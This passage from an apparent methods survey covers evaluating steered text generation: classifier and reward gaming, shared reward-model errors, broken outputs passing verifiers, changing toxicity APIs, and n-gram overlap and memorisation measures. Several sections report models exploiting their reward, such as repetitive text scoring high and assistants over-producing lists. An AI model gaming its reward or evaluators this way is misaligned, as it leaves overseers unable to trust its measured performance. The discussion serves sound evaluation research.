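A classifier's mistakes matter more when someone trains a text generator to score well on it, because training then favours any text the classifier accepts, whether or not it has the intended style. De Langis and colleagues imagined a generator that could make every output positive by always replying "This is great, I love it!" Pauli and colleagues cite another trick, copying the source sentence and adding a few words typical of the style, which would also pass a check on content.

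De Langis and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. They used the same style classifiers to calculate the reward and then to measure style accuracy. Some versions of the model produced highly repetitive text that earned a high reward. The researchers discarded training runs that moved too far from the original model and checked the remaining outputs for perplexity and repeated word pairs.

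Perplexity and the rate of repeated word pairs were both useful checks. When the target was negative, informal text, two ways of computing the reward gave almost the same perplexity (32.3 and 31.5) but different repetition rates (0.28 and 0.17). Perplexity can miss repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. A third way gave little repetition but a perplexity of 98.9.

The researchers also had three people compare outputs from two of the versions for 100 prompts, and they preferred the version with the better automatic scores. But both versions had learned from the same classifiers, so this comparison can't show how much those classifiers overrated them.

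Hallinan and colleagues tested for gaming more directly. Their system, STEER, rewrites text in 11 styles, including Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets. Its reward comes from three scores between 0 and 1: the probability of the target style according to a RoBERTa-large classifier, fluency, and similarity in meaning to the source. The main version of STEER learns from the three scores separately, while the evaluation multiplies them into one. They then rescored every system with three replacement measures not used in training.

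| System | Original measures | Replacement measures | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEER | 34.3 | 29.4 | −14% |
| STRAP, an earlier rewriting system | 14.6 | 13.3 | −9% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 11.0 | 8.9 | −19% |
| GPT-3, ten examples | 14.7 | 11.0 | −25% |

STEER's score fell by 4.9 points under the replacement measures but stayed more than twice as high as any other. The new measures were probably just stricter, since GPT-3 lost a larger share of its score despite never having trained against the original ones. The fall is therefore not good evidence that STEER gamed the original measures. The order below STEER did change, as STRAP overtook GPT-3 with ten examples.

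### Choosing an independent second classifier

This check could reveal gaming only if it fooled the original measures but not the replacements. The replacement style classifier was another RoBERTa-large, trained on the same data with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the training examples. A second seed guards against the quirks of a single training run. But both classifiers started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, so they could have learned the same content shortcuts, and the check could miss gaming that exploited them.

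In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a shared starting point matters for reward models, which predict how much people would like a reply. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. For each size and task, the resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

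The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several outputs and had the others score its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first scored its choices higher than models from other runs did, because they made some of the same errors and overrated the outputs that benefited from them.

No text generator was trained in this part of the study, so selection alone was enough to exploit the errors. The same problem can arise with steering vectors, even though they usually don't come from training against a classifier. A researcher who tries dozens of layers and steering strengths and keeps the setting with the best classifier score may also be selecting outputs that the classifier overrates.

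Separate pretraining helped but didn't solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs. After training, about half of its replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. All five reward models made similar mistakes, so averaging their scores didn't correct them. They also found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data could overstate the gains. A prompted judge model that had not seen the data detected more cases where further training made the replies worse.

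Reward models predict preferences rather than style, so the effect could be larger or smaller for style classifiers, but the same reasoning applies. A held-out classifier should have a different pretrained base and, if possible, be trained on labelled data from a different source. It also shouldn't be used to choose settings, because a researcher who keeps adjusting the method until its output scores well on the held-out classifier is optimising for that classifier too.

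Simple counts need no classifier. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists with a short search pattern and compared their frequency with that in the human data. A steering study could likewise compare reply length, common opening phrases and repeated words with those in genuine examples of the target style.

Subtle styles are hard for people to spot-check. Hallinan and colleagues gave three language-processing experts a description and 20 examples of each of their 11 styles, then asked them to label 110 genuine texts by style. The experts were right 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 84.5% for the classifier. The researchers concluded that a classifier is better suited to the task. In their main human evaluation, people therefore rated only fluency and meaning, and the style score still came from the classifier that had supplied the reward.

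The classifier's 84.5% accuracy doesn't show that it can judge STEER's outputs, though. The 110 texts were genuine samples from the same corpus as its training data, so topic could help identify the style, and no one had optimised them to score well on it. People can also help judge the outputs. They may not be able to tell prose from the 1810s and the 1890s apart, but they would notice if every rewrite began with the same phrase.

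### Broken text that passes

Strong steering can produce text unlike anything in a classifier's training data. A classifier that must choose between "formal" and "informal" will give a page of repeated words one of those labels, even though neither is correct. Hallinan and colleagues' classifier gives each style an independent probability, so it can reject a text for all 11 styles, but it may not do so for gibberish.

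*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that some attempts to steer models into answering harmful requests produced only repeated words, repeated punctuation or placeholder fragments. The paper warns that automated safety classifiers may count such outputs as successful steering. In one example, a variant of the paper's method looked successful under automatic evaluation but had produced incoherent text.

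Simple programs make the same kind of mistake. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when the developer's instruction conflicts with the user's. They wrote programs, called verifiers, to check which instruction a reply followed, and then steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the developer's side.

In one test, the developer asked for the present tense, while the user asked for the past tense and for ways to save money on a tight budget. Without steering, the model gave advice in the past tense. With a steering strength of 5, it replied, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money", and continued in the same gloomy way. This reply was in the future tense and gave no advice, but it was accepted as present tense by the verifier, which mainly counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as success.

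In another setting, the verifiers counted 27.6% of the 768 outputs (about 212) as following the developer. But 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. Only about 13 were not, so at least 199 of the outputs counted as following the developer must have been loops.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues responded by labelling the quality of every output with a set of rules and computing the success rate only among outputs that passed:

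genuine success rate = genuine outputs that follow the developer / all genuine outputs

The best steering vector raised this rate from 0.132 without steering to 0.530. The filter removes loops, but the filtered rate can be high even when few outputs survive. If ten of the 13 surviving outputs in the bad setting had followed the developer, the genuine success rate would have been 77%, even though almost all the outputs were broken. Dividing by all outputs instead would give 1.3%. Studies that use the filtered rate should also report how many outputs survived the filter.

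The gloomy reply about saving money is fluent, so a filter for repetition would probably not catch it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues recommend a verifier that checks for present-tense verbs instead of the absence of past-tense ones. They also audited their 41 verifier pairs by reading samples of replies, including refusals and borderline cases, and revised 19 pairs. They accepted a revision only if it improved the labels on conflicting instructions without making them worse on simple ones.

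A general test of instruction-following may also miss the damage early on. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards various personas, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, did not show the early decline in coherence.

Reading outputs is the most direct remedy, and how many to read depends on how rare the fault is. If 5% of the passing outputs share a fault, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The sample should come from outputs that the classifier accepted, especially those produced at the strongest steering settings, where broken text is most likely to count as success.

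### Scoring services that change

A classifier can also change between experiments if another organization hosts it. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Much of the research on guided decoding, including work on PPLM and GeDi, used it to test whether a method made a model's output less toxic.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent old texts back to the service to see whether the scores had changed. One set was RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 text openings that researchers had scored by September 2020, when 21,744 of them counted as toxic. In February 2023, the service scored only 11,676 of the same openings as toxic.

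The new scores also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 language models by the share of their outputs that the service considered toxic. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored outputs, 13 models had a different score and 24 had a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Papers that copy scores from earlier papers are especially vulnerable. The paper on UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, took competing methods' scores from older work. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's outputs only months after publication, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Once they had rescored all the methods together, UDDIA compared less favourably with its competitors than in the published figures.

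Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the classifier, because insults and coded language change. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw did so without version numbers or a record of changes. The paper also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That is fewer than a hundred words, so the service could miss toxic or broken text at the end of a typical steered reply.

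Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that it often contributed to the gaming problem too. For DExperts, a guided-decoding method, researchers used Perspective's scores both to label the training data and to grade the results, so a method that reproduced Perspective's mistakes would have received credit for them.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to get Perspective scores for newly steered text.

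The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reproduces Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it also treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model name researchers use to access it always points to the latest version, so its scores could change in the same way.

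Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with downloadable weights and a clear version number. A researcher who keeps a copy can run the same classifier years later. It will gradually get worse at recognising new insults, but any change in the scores will come from the texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that researchers who must use an outside service publish the outputs along with the scores and the scoring date, and rescore older outputs whenever they compare them with new ones. Researchers who add models to a benchmark over time should also keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it with every addition. If the control scores change, they need to rescore all the earlier models.

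## Computing overlap with training text

Overlap measures compare an output word by word with text it may have come from, so they can detect a recitation like the one in the soup recipe. The result depends on which comparison text the researcher chooses and what counts as a match.

### Four texts to compare with

The same amount of overlap means different things for different texts.

| Comparison text | Example | What high overlap suggests |
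|---|---|---|
| Steering examples | The sentence about six lanes of traffic | Warning: the model may be repeating them |
| Pretraining corpus | Web pages from the model's original training | Warning: the model may be repeating them |
| Input being rewritten | A chatty recipe that the user wants in formal English | Ambiguous: the content is intact, or the style has hardly changed |
| Reference answer | The correct answer to a factual question | Success |

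The steering examples are the easiest to check, because the researcher has all of them. Senadeera and Ive (2022), in *Controlled Text Generation using T5 based Encoder-Decoder Soft Prompt Tuning*, steered a small model towards positive or negative film reviews with soft prompts, short lists of learned vectors placed before the model's input. They tuned these vectors on 50,000 Amazon reviews, then searched those reviews for the n-grams in the model's output. They also compared the output with separate test reviews, which is a useful baseline because film reviews share phrases like "it is a waste of" even when nobody has copied them.

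If the target is one person's style, overlap with that person's writing can also be a good sign, as in the BLEU tests by Jangra and colleagues. But if that writing also supplied the steering examples, a high score could mean either good imitation or copying.

A model that quotes its prompt is not reciting its training text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) therefore shortened each match by the longest string it shared with the prompt. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) instead counted text from the prompt as duplicated, because they wanted to know how much new language a model could compose.

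In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) used overlap with a reference answer as a sign of success. They took 260 factual questions that Gemma-2-2B had answered incorrectly and recorded its activations while it processed each correct answer with an explanation. They then gave the model only the question and steered it towards those activations. With their best method, 113 of the 260 replies (43.5%) had a token overlap of at least 0.5 with the correct answer, but a judge model with a strict rubric rated only 34 replies correct.

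Even without steering, 20.4% of the replies reached a token overlap of 0.5 with the correct answer, although the judge had marked all of them wrong. In one case, the correct answer was Harvard University and the unsteered model chose the University of London. If token overlap is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, the word "University" alone gives a score of 0.5.

In this experiment, the correct answer also appeared in the text used to produce the steering activations. A researcher checking for recitation would therefore treat the same overlap as a warning sign.

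### The formulas applied to one sentence

Suppose a training text reads "the fog crept over the bridge at dawn and the gulls fell silent", and the model writes the same sentence with "dusk" instead of "dawn". Each version has 13 words and therefore ten 4-grams.

Let A be the set of distinct n-grams in the output and B the set in the training text. The simplest measure is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the training text:

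share = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Six of the output's ten 4-grams are in the training text, so the share is 60%. The other four contain the changed word, "dusk". The share falls quickly as n grows because longer n-grams are more likely to include that word.

| n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared n-grams | 10 of 12 | 8 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
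| Share | 83% | 73% | 60% | 44% | 25% | 14% | 0% |

N-gram novelty is 1 minus this share, or 40% for 4-grams. High novelty does not mean good writing. Professional writers rated expressions for *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), and about 91% of those in the most novel quarter were not judged creative.

Jaccard similarity divides the shared n-grams by all the distinct n-grams in either text:

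J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two sentences have 14 distinct 4-grams between them, so J is 6/14, or 0.43. This measure suits texts of similar length. If the training sentence were part of a 1,000-word story, J would fall to about 6/1,001, or 0.006, although the output would still be just as close to that sentence.

The longest shared run is "the fog crept over the bridge at", which is seven words long. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) record, at every word, the length of the longest matching run that ends there. For the fog sentence, this length rises from 1 to 7, drops to 0 at "dusk" and then rises from 1 to 5. The maximum is 7 and the mean is 43/13, or 3.3. One very long copied passage can dominate such a mean, so McCoy and colleagues capped each word's score at 5 in a similar measure.

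Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, count words instead of n-grams:

L-uniqueness = words outside every matching run of at least L words / all words

With L = 4, only "dusk" is outside a matching run, so L-uniqueness is 1/13, or 8%. Matching runs cover 92% of the words, but only 60% of the 4-grams match, because the one changed word is in four of them. With L = 6, the last five words no longer count as a match, and L-uniqueness rises to 46%. With L = 8, it is 100%.

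Lu and colleagues add up these values over a range of L and call the total the Creativity Index. For L from 5 to 8, the fog output scores 2.0 out of a possible 4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the index with a lower and an upper limit on L. The upper limit matters because L-uniqueness stays at 1 once L exceeds the length of the longest match, so each further value of L would add 1 to the score.

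ROUGE-L, which comes from research on automatic summaries, allows gaps. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, here all 12 words except the changed one. With LCS as the length of that sequence,

P = LCS / words in the output

R = LCS / words in the training text

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

P and R are both 12/13, so ROUGE-L is also 12/13, or about 0.92.

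BLEU combines the shares for n-grams of one to four words, p₁ to p₄. It counts repeated n-grams too, but only as often as they occur in the training text:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, a penalty for short outputs, equals exp(1 − training length / output length) if the output is shorter than the training text, and 1 otherwise. The fog output scores (12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10)^(1/4), or 0.76.

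The penalty stops a translation system from scoring well by leaving words out, but it makes BLEU worse at detecting copied text. If the model wrote only the first seven words of the training sentence, BLEU would be 0.42 even though every word was copied.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses BLEU to compare a model's continuation of a training passage with the real one. It also uses edit similarity, which is the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the text's length and then subtracted from 1. If two 63-character sentences differ only because one has "dawn" where the other has "dusk", three characters change, so their edit similarity is 1 − 3/63, or about 0.95.

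### Why the verdict depends on the measure

According to the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), researchers set the BLEU threshold for approximate memorisation at 0.75 after inspecting examples. The fog output's BLEU score is just above that threshold. If the model had also changed "gulls" to "crows", the score would have been 0.57 and the sentence would have counted as new.

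A search for shared 8-grams finds no match here, even though only one word has changed. A search for shared 50-character strings also finds none, because the longest shared string has 34 characters. The survey also describes a rule that counts a token as memorised if it belongs to a 50-token string from the training data. A 13-word sentence is too short to meet that rule on its own, even if the model copied it perfectly.

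The next table adds two more outputs. One rearranges the training sentence to read "the gulls fell silent at dawn and the fog crept over the bridge". The other, "the cat slept on the chair at noon and the dog stayed outside", is about something else.

| Output | 4-grams shared | Longest run | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dusk" for "dawn" | 60% | 7 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Rearranged sentence | 50% | 6 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
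| Cat and dog | 0% | 2 | 0.38 | 0 |

BLEU gives the sentence with the changed word and the rearranged sentence the same score. ROUGE-L drops by half for the rearranged sentence because its words are no longer in the original order. ROUGE-L is almost as high for the cat and dog example, because "the", "the", "at", "and" and "the" occur in the same order in both sentences. Longer texts have more of these common words to match, so a moderate ROUGE-L is weak evidence of copying.

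For steering examples, the 4-gram share and the longest run are a sensible pair to report, because the share detects many short copied phrases and the run detects a single sentence copied verbatim.

### Searching a pretraining corpus

A laptop can compare an output with a few hundred steering examples almost instantly. Pretraining corpora are too large to scan for every output, so researchers build an index once and search the index.

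*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) uses hashing to check whether text occurs in the Pile, a public corpus of books, code and web pages. The corpus is first cut into 50-character tiles. A hash function turns each tile into several positions in a long row of bits, called a Bloom filter, and the program sets those bits to 1. To check an output, the program hashes every 50-character stretch of it and looks up the corresponding bits. If they are all 1, the stretch probably occurs in the corpus. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the corpus. It never misses a stored tile, but about one in a thousand other strings matches by accident.

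However, the filter can miss short copies. A copied passage is certain to contain a whole tile only if it has at least 99 characters. The fog sentence has 63, so if the tile boundaries fell at random, it would contain a whole tile only 28% of the time (14 of 50 possible positions), and the filter would usually miss even an exact copy of it.

A Bloom filter also doesn't show where a match came from. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model that writes code, recommends using one as a quick first check before searching the full training data. MinHash, another hashing method, keeps a small sample of hash values from each document. The share of values that two documents have in common estimates their Jaccard similarity, so developers use MinHash to remove near-duplicates from a corpus.

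A suffix array can find exact matches of any length. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all the places where "the fog crept" occurs are next to each other. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such an index using 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list. It can count a phrase's occurrences in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

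A 100-word reply contains about 5,000 runs of words, and looking up each one would be wasteful. Lu and colleagues' search method starts at the first word and extends the run until it no longer matches the training text, then drops words from the front until it matches again and resumes extending. Both ends of the run only move forward, so 100 words need at most 200 lookups.

Other indexes make different tradeoffs between storage and speed. Merrill and colleagues use a graph whose search time does not depend on the size of the corpus, but the graph needs 29 bytes per token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed both the text and the suffix array. Their index is 44% of the size of the corpus, which let them cover 46 TB of text, but a 1,000-character query can take 25 seconds.

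All these indexes need exact matches, so they can miss a copy if a few words have changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this in code. Renaming variables broke long matches into short pieces that many files shared, so an exact-match tool no longer ranked the true source first.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that allows for changed, added and missing words. The program builds up the search phrase one word at a time, tries words with similar vectors and drops any candidate phrase that does not occur in the corpus. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. If two phrases differ only in that one has "dawn" where the other has "dusk", their similarity score equals the similarity of those two words. Similar vectors don't guarantee the same meaning. For example, the program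 gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that shows users where parts of a reply occur in the training data. It works with the OLMo models, whose 4.6 trillion training tokens are public, and takes about 4.5 seconds per reply. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every matching run that is not part of a longer one. For the fog output, these are "the fog crept over the bridge at" and "and the gulls fell silent".
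2. Keep the runs that are least likely by chance, judged by how common their words are. The limit is one run for every 20 tokens of the reply, rounded up.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each run.
4. Merge overlapping runs, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation.

The second step discards most matches, so the share of text that OLMoTrace highlights is not an overlap score. If the fog sentence were the whole reply, the tool would highlight only one of its two runs. Runs also end at full stops, so a copied paragraph appears as separate sentences. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the reply.

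### Tokens, capitals and punctuation

Differences in capitalization and punctuation can hide a word-for-word copy. Suppose the model reproduces the original fog sentence as "The fog crept over the bridge at dawn, and the gulls fell silent." If the program splits text only at spaces, "The", "dawn," and "silent." no longer match the original. The share of matching 4-grams falls to 40%, lower than for the output with "dusk".

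Researchers normalise both texts before comparing them. Senadeera and Ive removed punctuation and contractions, and Marone and Van Durme standardised the spacing so that differently indented code would still match. The *StarCoder* index ignores capital letters and converts accented letters to plain ones. But normalisation can hide real differences, for example when a steered style consists partly of unusual punctuation. In that case, it is worth reporting the overlap with and without normalisation.

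The unit used to measure overlap also matters. According to Aerni and colleagues, 50 tokens correspond to 150–200 characters, so a threshold of 50 tokens requires a match three to four times as long as a threshold of 50 characters does. Marone and Van Durme found that roughly eight words take up about 52 characters in the Pile.

Different models also split the same text into different tokens, so infini-gram needed separate indexes of the Pile for Llama-2 and GPT-Neo. Infini-gram mini avoids this by indexing the raw bytes of the text.

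### When the pretraining corpus is not public

Adding a steering vector requires access to a model's weights, but developers can publish the weights without the training text, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. A researcher can still check the outputs against the steering examples. The cleanest way to check for overlap with the pretraining corpus is to run the same experiment on a model with public training data, such as OLMo or Pythia.

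Another option is a substitute corpus. Aerni and colleagues collected 10 TB of web text from before March 2022 and measured

overlap rate = characters in matching strings of at least 50 characters / all characters

They call the result a lower bound because the models also trained on newer and private text. That holds only if the models trained on the pages that matched, since a match with a page outside the training data would raise the estimate.

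The result also depends heavily on the 50-character minimum. If the substitute corpus contained the fog sentence, the output with "dusk" would have an overlap rate of 0% under that minimum and 54% under a 30-character minimum.

Lu and colleagues needed a substitute for GPT-4's training text because their web corpus was two years too old. They gave 150,000 sentences to three openly available models, had the models continue each one, and searched the resulting documents for phrases from GPT-4's output. They expected models with similar training data to pick up similar phrases. The search shows how much GPT-4 writes like other models, but a rare passage that only GPT-4 had memorised would look original.

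Developers could also release a Bloom filter of their training data, as Marone and Van Durme suggest. Outsiders could use it to test for a string, but it contains only hashes of the text, so developers would not have to publish the data itself.

Researchers may not need to know the true level of overlap to test whether steering increases copying. They can compare overlap scores for steered and unsteered replies to the same prompts. Gaps in the substitute corpus would usually lower both scores, so the difference between them is easier to trust than either score alone.

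### Text length and corpus size

Some measures fall as the output gets longer, even when the copied text stays the same. The recited soup recipe has 48 words, and 19 of them are the steering sentence, so 16 of its 45 4-grams match, or 36%. If the recipe had 480 words and contained the same sentence, the share would be 3%. The longest matching run would be 19 words in both recipes.

The longest run has the opposite problem, because a longer output has more chances to match something by accident. Marone and Van Durme found that 1.6% of 50-character strings in a large part of the Pile also occurred elsewhere. If each 50-character piece of a reply had that chance independently, a 600-character reply would have an 18% chance of at least one match, and a 6,000-character reply would have an 86% chance. A steering method that makes replies longer could therefore seem to increase copying. Cutting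 all replies to the same length before comparing them avoids this.

Shorter strings match far more often. The figure in the Pile was 7.5% for 25 characters and 79% for 10.

Measured overlap also depends on corpus size, because adding documents can only add matches. McCoy and colleagues compared human-written text with a corpus of 103 million words and found that 31% of its three-word sequences were new. The infini-gram team took each token in human-written text and measured how long a run of the tokens just before it also occurred in 360 billion tokens of the Pile. The median was six tokens, even though the team had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts.

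Human-written text from the same domain is a good baseline only if it is not in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues first tried the Pile's validation texts, but many of these also appeared in the training part, so their matching runs averaged 29.9 tokens. The average was 4.7 tokens for Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

A seven-word run like the one in the fog output is quite ordinary in a corpus of hundreds of billions of words, but it would be striking if it came from one of a hundred steering examples.

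## What overlap shows about copying and memorisation

A word-by-word comparison can show that the recited soup recipe shares 19 consecutive words with a steering example, but not where the model got them. They could have come from the steering vector, the prompt, or a web page in the pretraining corpus about the bridge.

### From matching words to memorisation

Each step from "the words match" to "the model memorised them" needs its own evidence.

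| Claim | Other possible explanations | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The output matches a text | Mistakes in splitting or normalising the words | A look at the two passages side by side |
| The model copied the text | Chance, stock phrases or a shared topic | Overlap in unsteered outputs and in human writing on the same topic |
| The model memorised the text | The prompt contained the words, or the model learned them from another source | A prompt without those words, and evidence that the model trained on the passage |

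Overlap with training text isn't memorisation if the model copied the words from the prompt or the steering vector supplied them. One way to rule out the vector is to switch it off and give the model the first half of the overlapping sentence. If the model still completes the sentence word for word, it had probably memorised it.

### How much overlap comes from chance

Any two long texts share some five-word phrases. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models reproduce books, measured this overlap as coverage, the share of a book's words that fall in runs of five or more words also found in the comparison text. Across 30 books, coverage averaged 0.90% against unrelated books and 11.10% against model-written text based on unrelated books. The second figure is probably higher mainly because the models had written 100 versions of every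 passage, which allowed far more accidental matches.

Given descriptions of passages in 81 books, the ordinary GPT-4o model reproduced 7.36% of the average book. This is eight times the first baseline but lower than the second. The second is the fairer comparison because it accounts for the amount of text, although it comes from fine-tuned models whose prose may be closer to a novelist's. Either way, 7.36% is weak evidence of copying.

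In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note that early studies of copyrighted text often had no negative controls, or tests on text the model can't have memorised. Without these controls, nobody can tell how much of the reported overlap would have occurred even if the model had memorised nothing.

### Matches that don't indicate copying

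Some phrases are so common that a match is no evidence of where the text came from. Others are rarer but hard to avoid when writing about a particular topic. Any text about the bridge is likely to contain "the Golden Gate Bridge", and many will contain the seven-word phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Steering towards the bridge will therefore increase overlap with the steering examples even if the model copies none of them. Comparing steered with unsteered replies doesn't solve this, because the unsteered replies are about a different topic, soup. The researcher also needs a baseline of human writing about the bridge that wasn't used for steering.

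Instructions can produce matches in the same way. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people and models to imitate a passage by the novelist Colson Whitehead from a description of its content. The original, a fine-tuned model's version and one of the three human versions all open with the words "Valentine Farm is a delusion". The description probably supplied the idea, since every imitation calls the farm or the dream behind it a delusion. A program that compared only the model's version with the original would have reported a five-word match.

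Famous quotations cause a different kind of false alarm, because the model may have memorised them from a source other than the text being tested. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model showed signs of memorisation in only four small parts of the book, which contained widely repeated quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Copyright notices caused similar matches in books published after the tested models had finished training.

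### The T5 film reviews

Senadeera and Ive tested their soft prompts for film reviews on two small models, GPT-2 and T5. They tested T5 with soft prompts alone and with added guided decoding, which used one model tuned for the target sentiment and another for the opposite. T5 with guided decoding shared 6.72% of its 5-grams with a set of reviews, compared with 0.25% for GPT-2 with a soft prompt.

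These figures measure overlap with the test reviews, which Senadeera and Ive used as input when generating the outputs. The models had not trained on those reviews, so the figures are not evidence that steering led to copying from the training data. The overlap with the training reviews is much lower.

| Model | 5-grams shared with training reviews | 5-grams shared with test reviews |
|---|---|---|
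| GPT-2 with a soft prompt | 0.67% | 0.25% |
| T5 with two soft prompts | 3.40% | 12.26% |
| T5 with two soft prompts and guided decoding | 0.99% | 6.72% |

There were five times as many training reviews as test reviews, so chance alone should produce more matches with the training reviews. GPT-2 fits this pattern, but both T5 versions had more matches with the test reviews, probably because they repeated parts of their input. Such repetition also makes the test reviews a poor baseline for chance overlap.

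The guided version shared only about 1.5 times as many 5-grams with the training reviews as GPT-2 did, and less than a third as many as the same T5 model without guided decoding. Guided decoding may not explain all of the drop from the unguided model, because the sampling temperature also rose from 1.0 to 1.1 for positive reviews and 1.8 for negative ones. A higher temperature makes word choices more random and long matches less likely.

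Senadeera and Ive also found that the guided outputs were worse, with poor grammar and frequent loops such as "is is is is". Loops like this rarely match a training review, so broken text lowers the overlap. A sentiment classifier assigned 92% of the guided outputs to the right class, up from 78% without guidance. Judged only by overlap and classifier accuracy, the version with the broken text looks better.

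Senadeera and Ive also read the phrases that the T5 model with two soft prompts shared with its training reviews. Most were stock phrases such as "this is a great example", and none contained the name of a person or film. The 3.40% overlap is therefore much less worrying than if it came from a few long passages.

### Does a vector bring back its steering examples?

There is less evidence about activation steering, and most of it is indirect. The Fusion Steering vectors increased overlap with the correct answers they were derived from, but each was made for a single question, whereas most steering vectors are averaged over many texts.

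*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested how much specific information a vector can carry. Jumle stored the change that a conversation caused in the activations of two Qwen models, and added it back in a later session when a related subject came up. Facts survived mainly as a single word for the model to say. The models cleanly used a stored fact at most 15% of the time, compared with 96–98% when the prompt contained the conversation.

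Jumle's explanation is that a model reading a text in its prompt can look up a different part of it for each question, whereas a stored vector adds the same change every time, so it can carry only content that doesn't depend on the question. If this is right, a bridge vector could easily make the model write "bridge" but could not easily make it recite a sentence about six lanes of traffic. The experiment measured the use of facts, though, not word-for-word repetition.

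A more direct test would be to divide the steering examples at random into two halves, build the vector from half A, and compare the outputs with both halves. Both halves have the same topic and style, so only copying should produce extra overlap with half A.

| Outputs | 5-grams shared with half A | 5-grams shared with half B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Steered with a vector from half A | 4.2% | 3.9% |

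Steering raises the overlap with half A by 2.7 percentage points. It also raises the overlap with half B, which was not used to build the vector, by 2.4 points. Only the remaining 0.3 points could be a sign of copying. Repeating the test with the halves swapped would show whether that difference is real or half A contains more common phrases.

This test doesn't work if the model memorised the texts during pretraining, because it might then reproduce either half. Newly invented texts avoid the problem. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a set of fictional documents made for studies of memorisation. Before fine-tuning, models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document when given its beginning. After repeated training, they could do this for the documents they had trained on, but they still almost never did it for held-out documents. Steering examples written in the same way would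 give a baseline with almost no memorisation.

### Imitating an author without copying

Chakrabarty and colleagues examined both style and copying. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the works of each of 30 living authors. Each resulting model wrote one passage, which readers compared with passages by current and former graduate students of creative writing. The readers saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to its voice and style, without knowing who or what had written each imitation.

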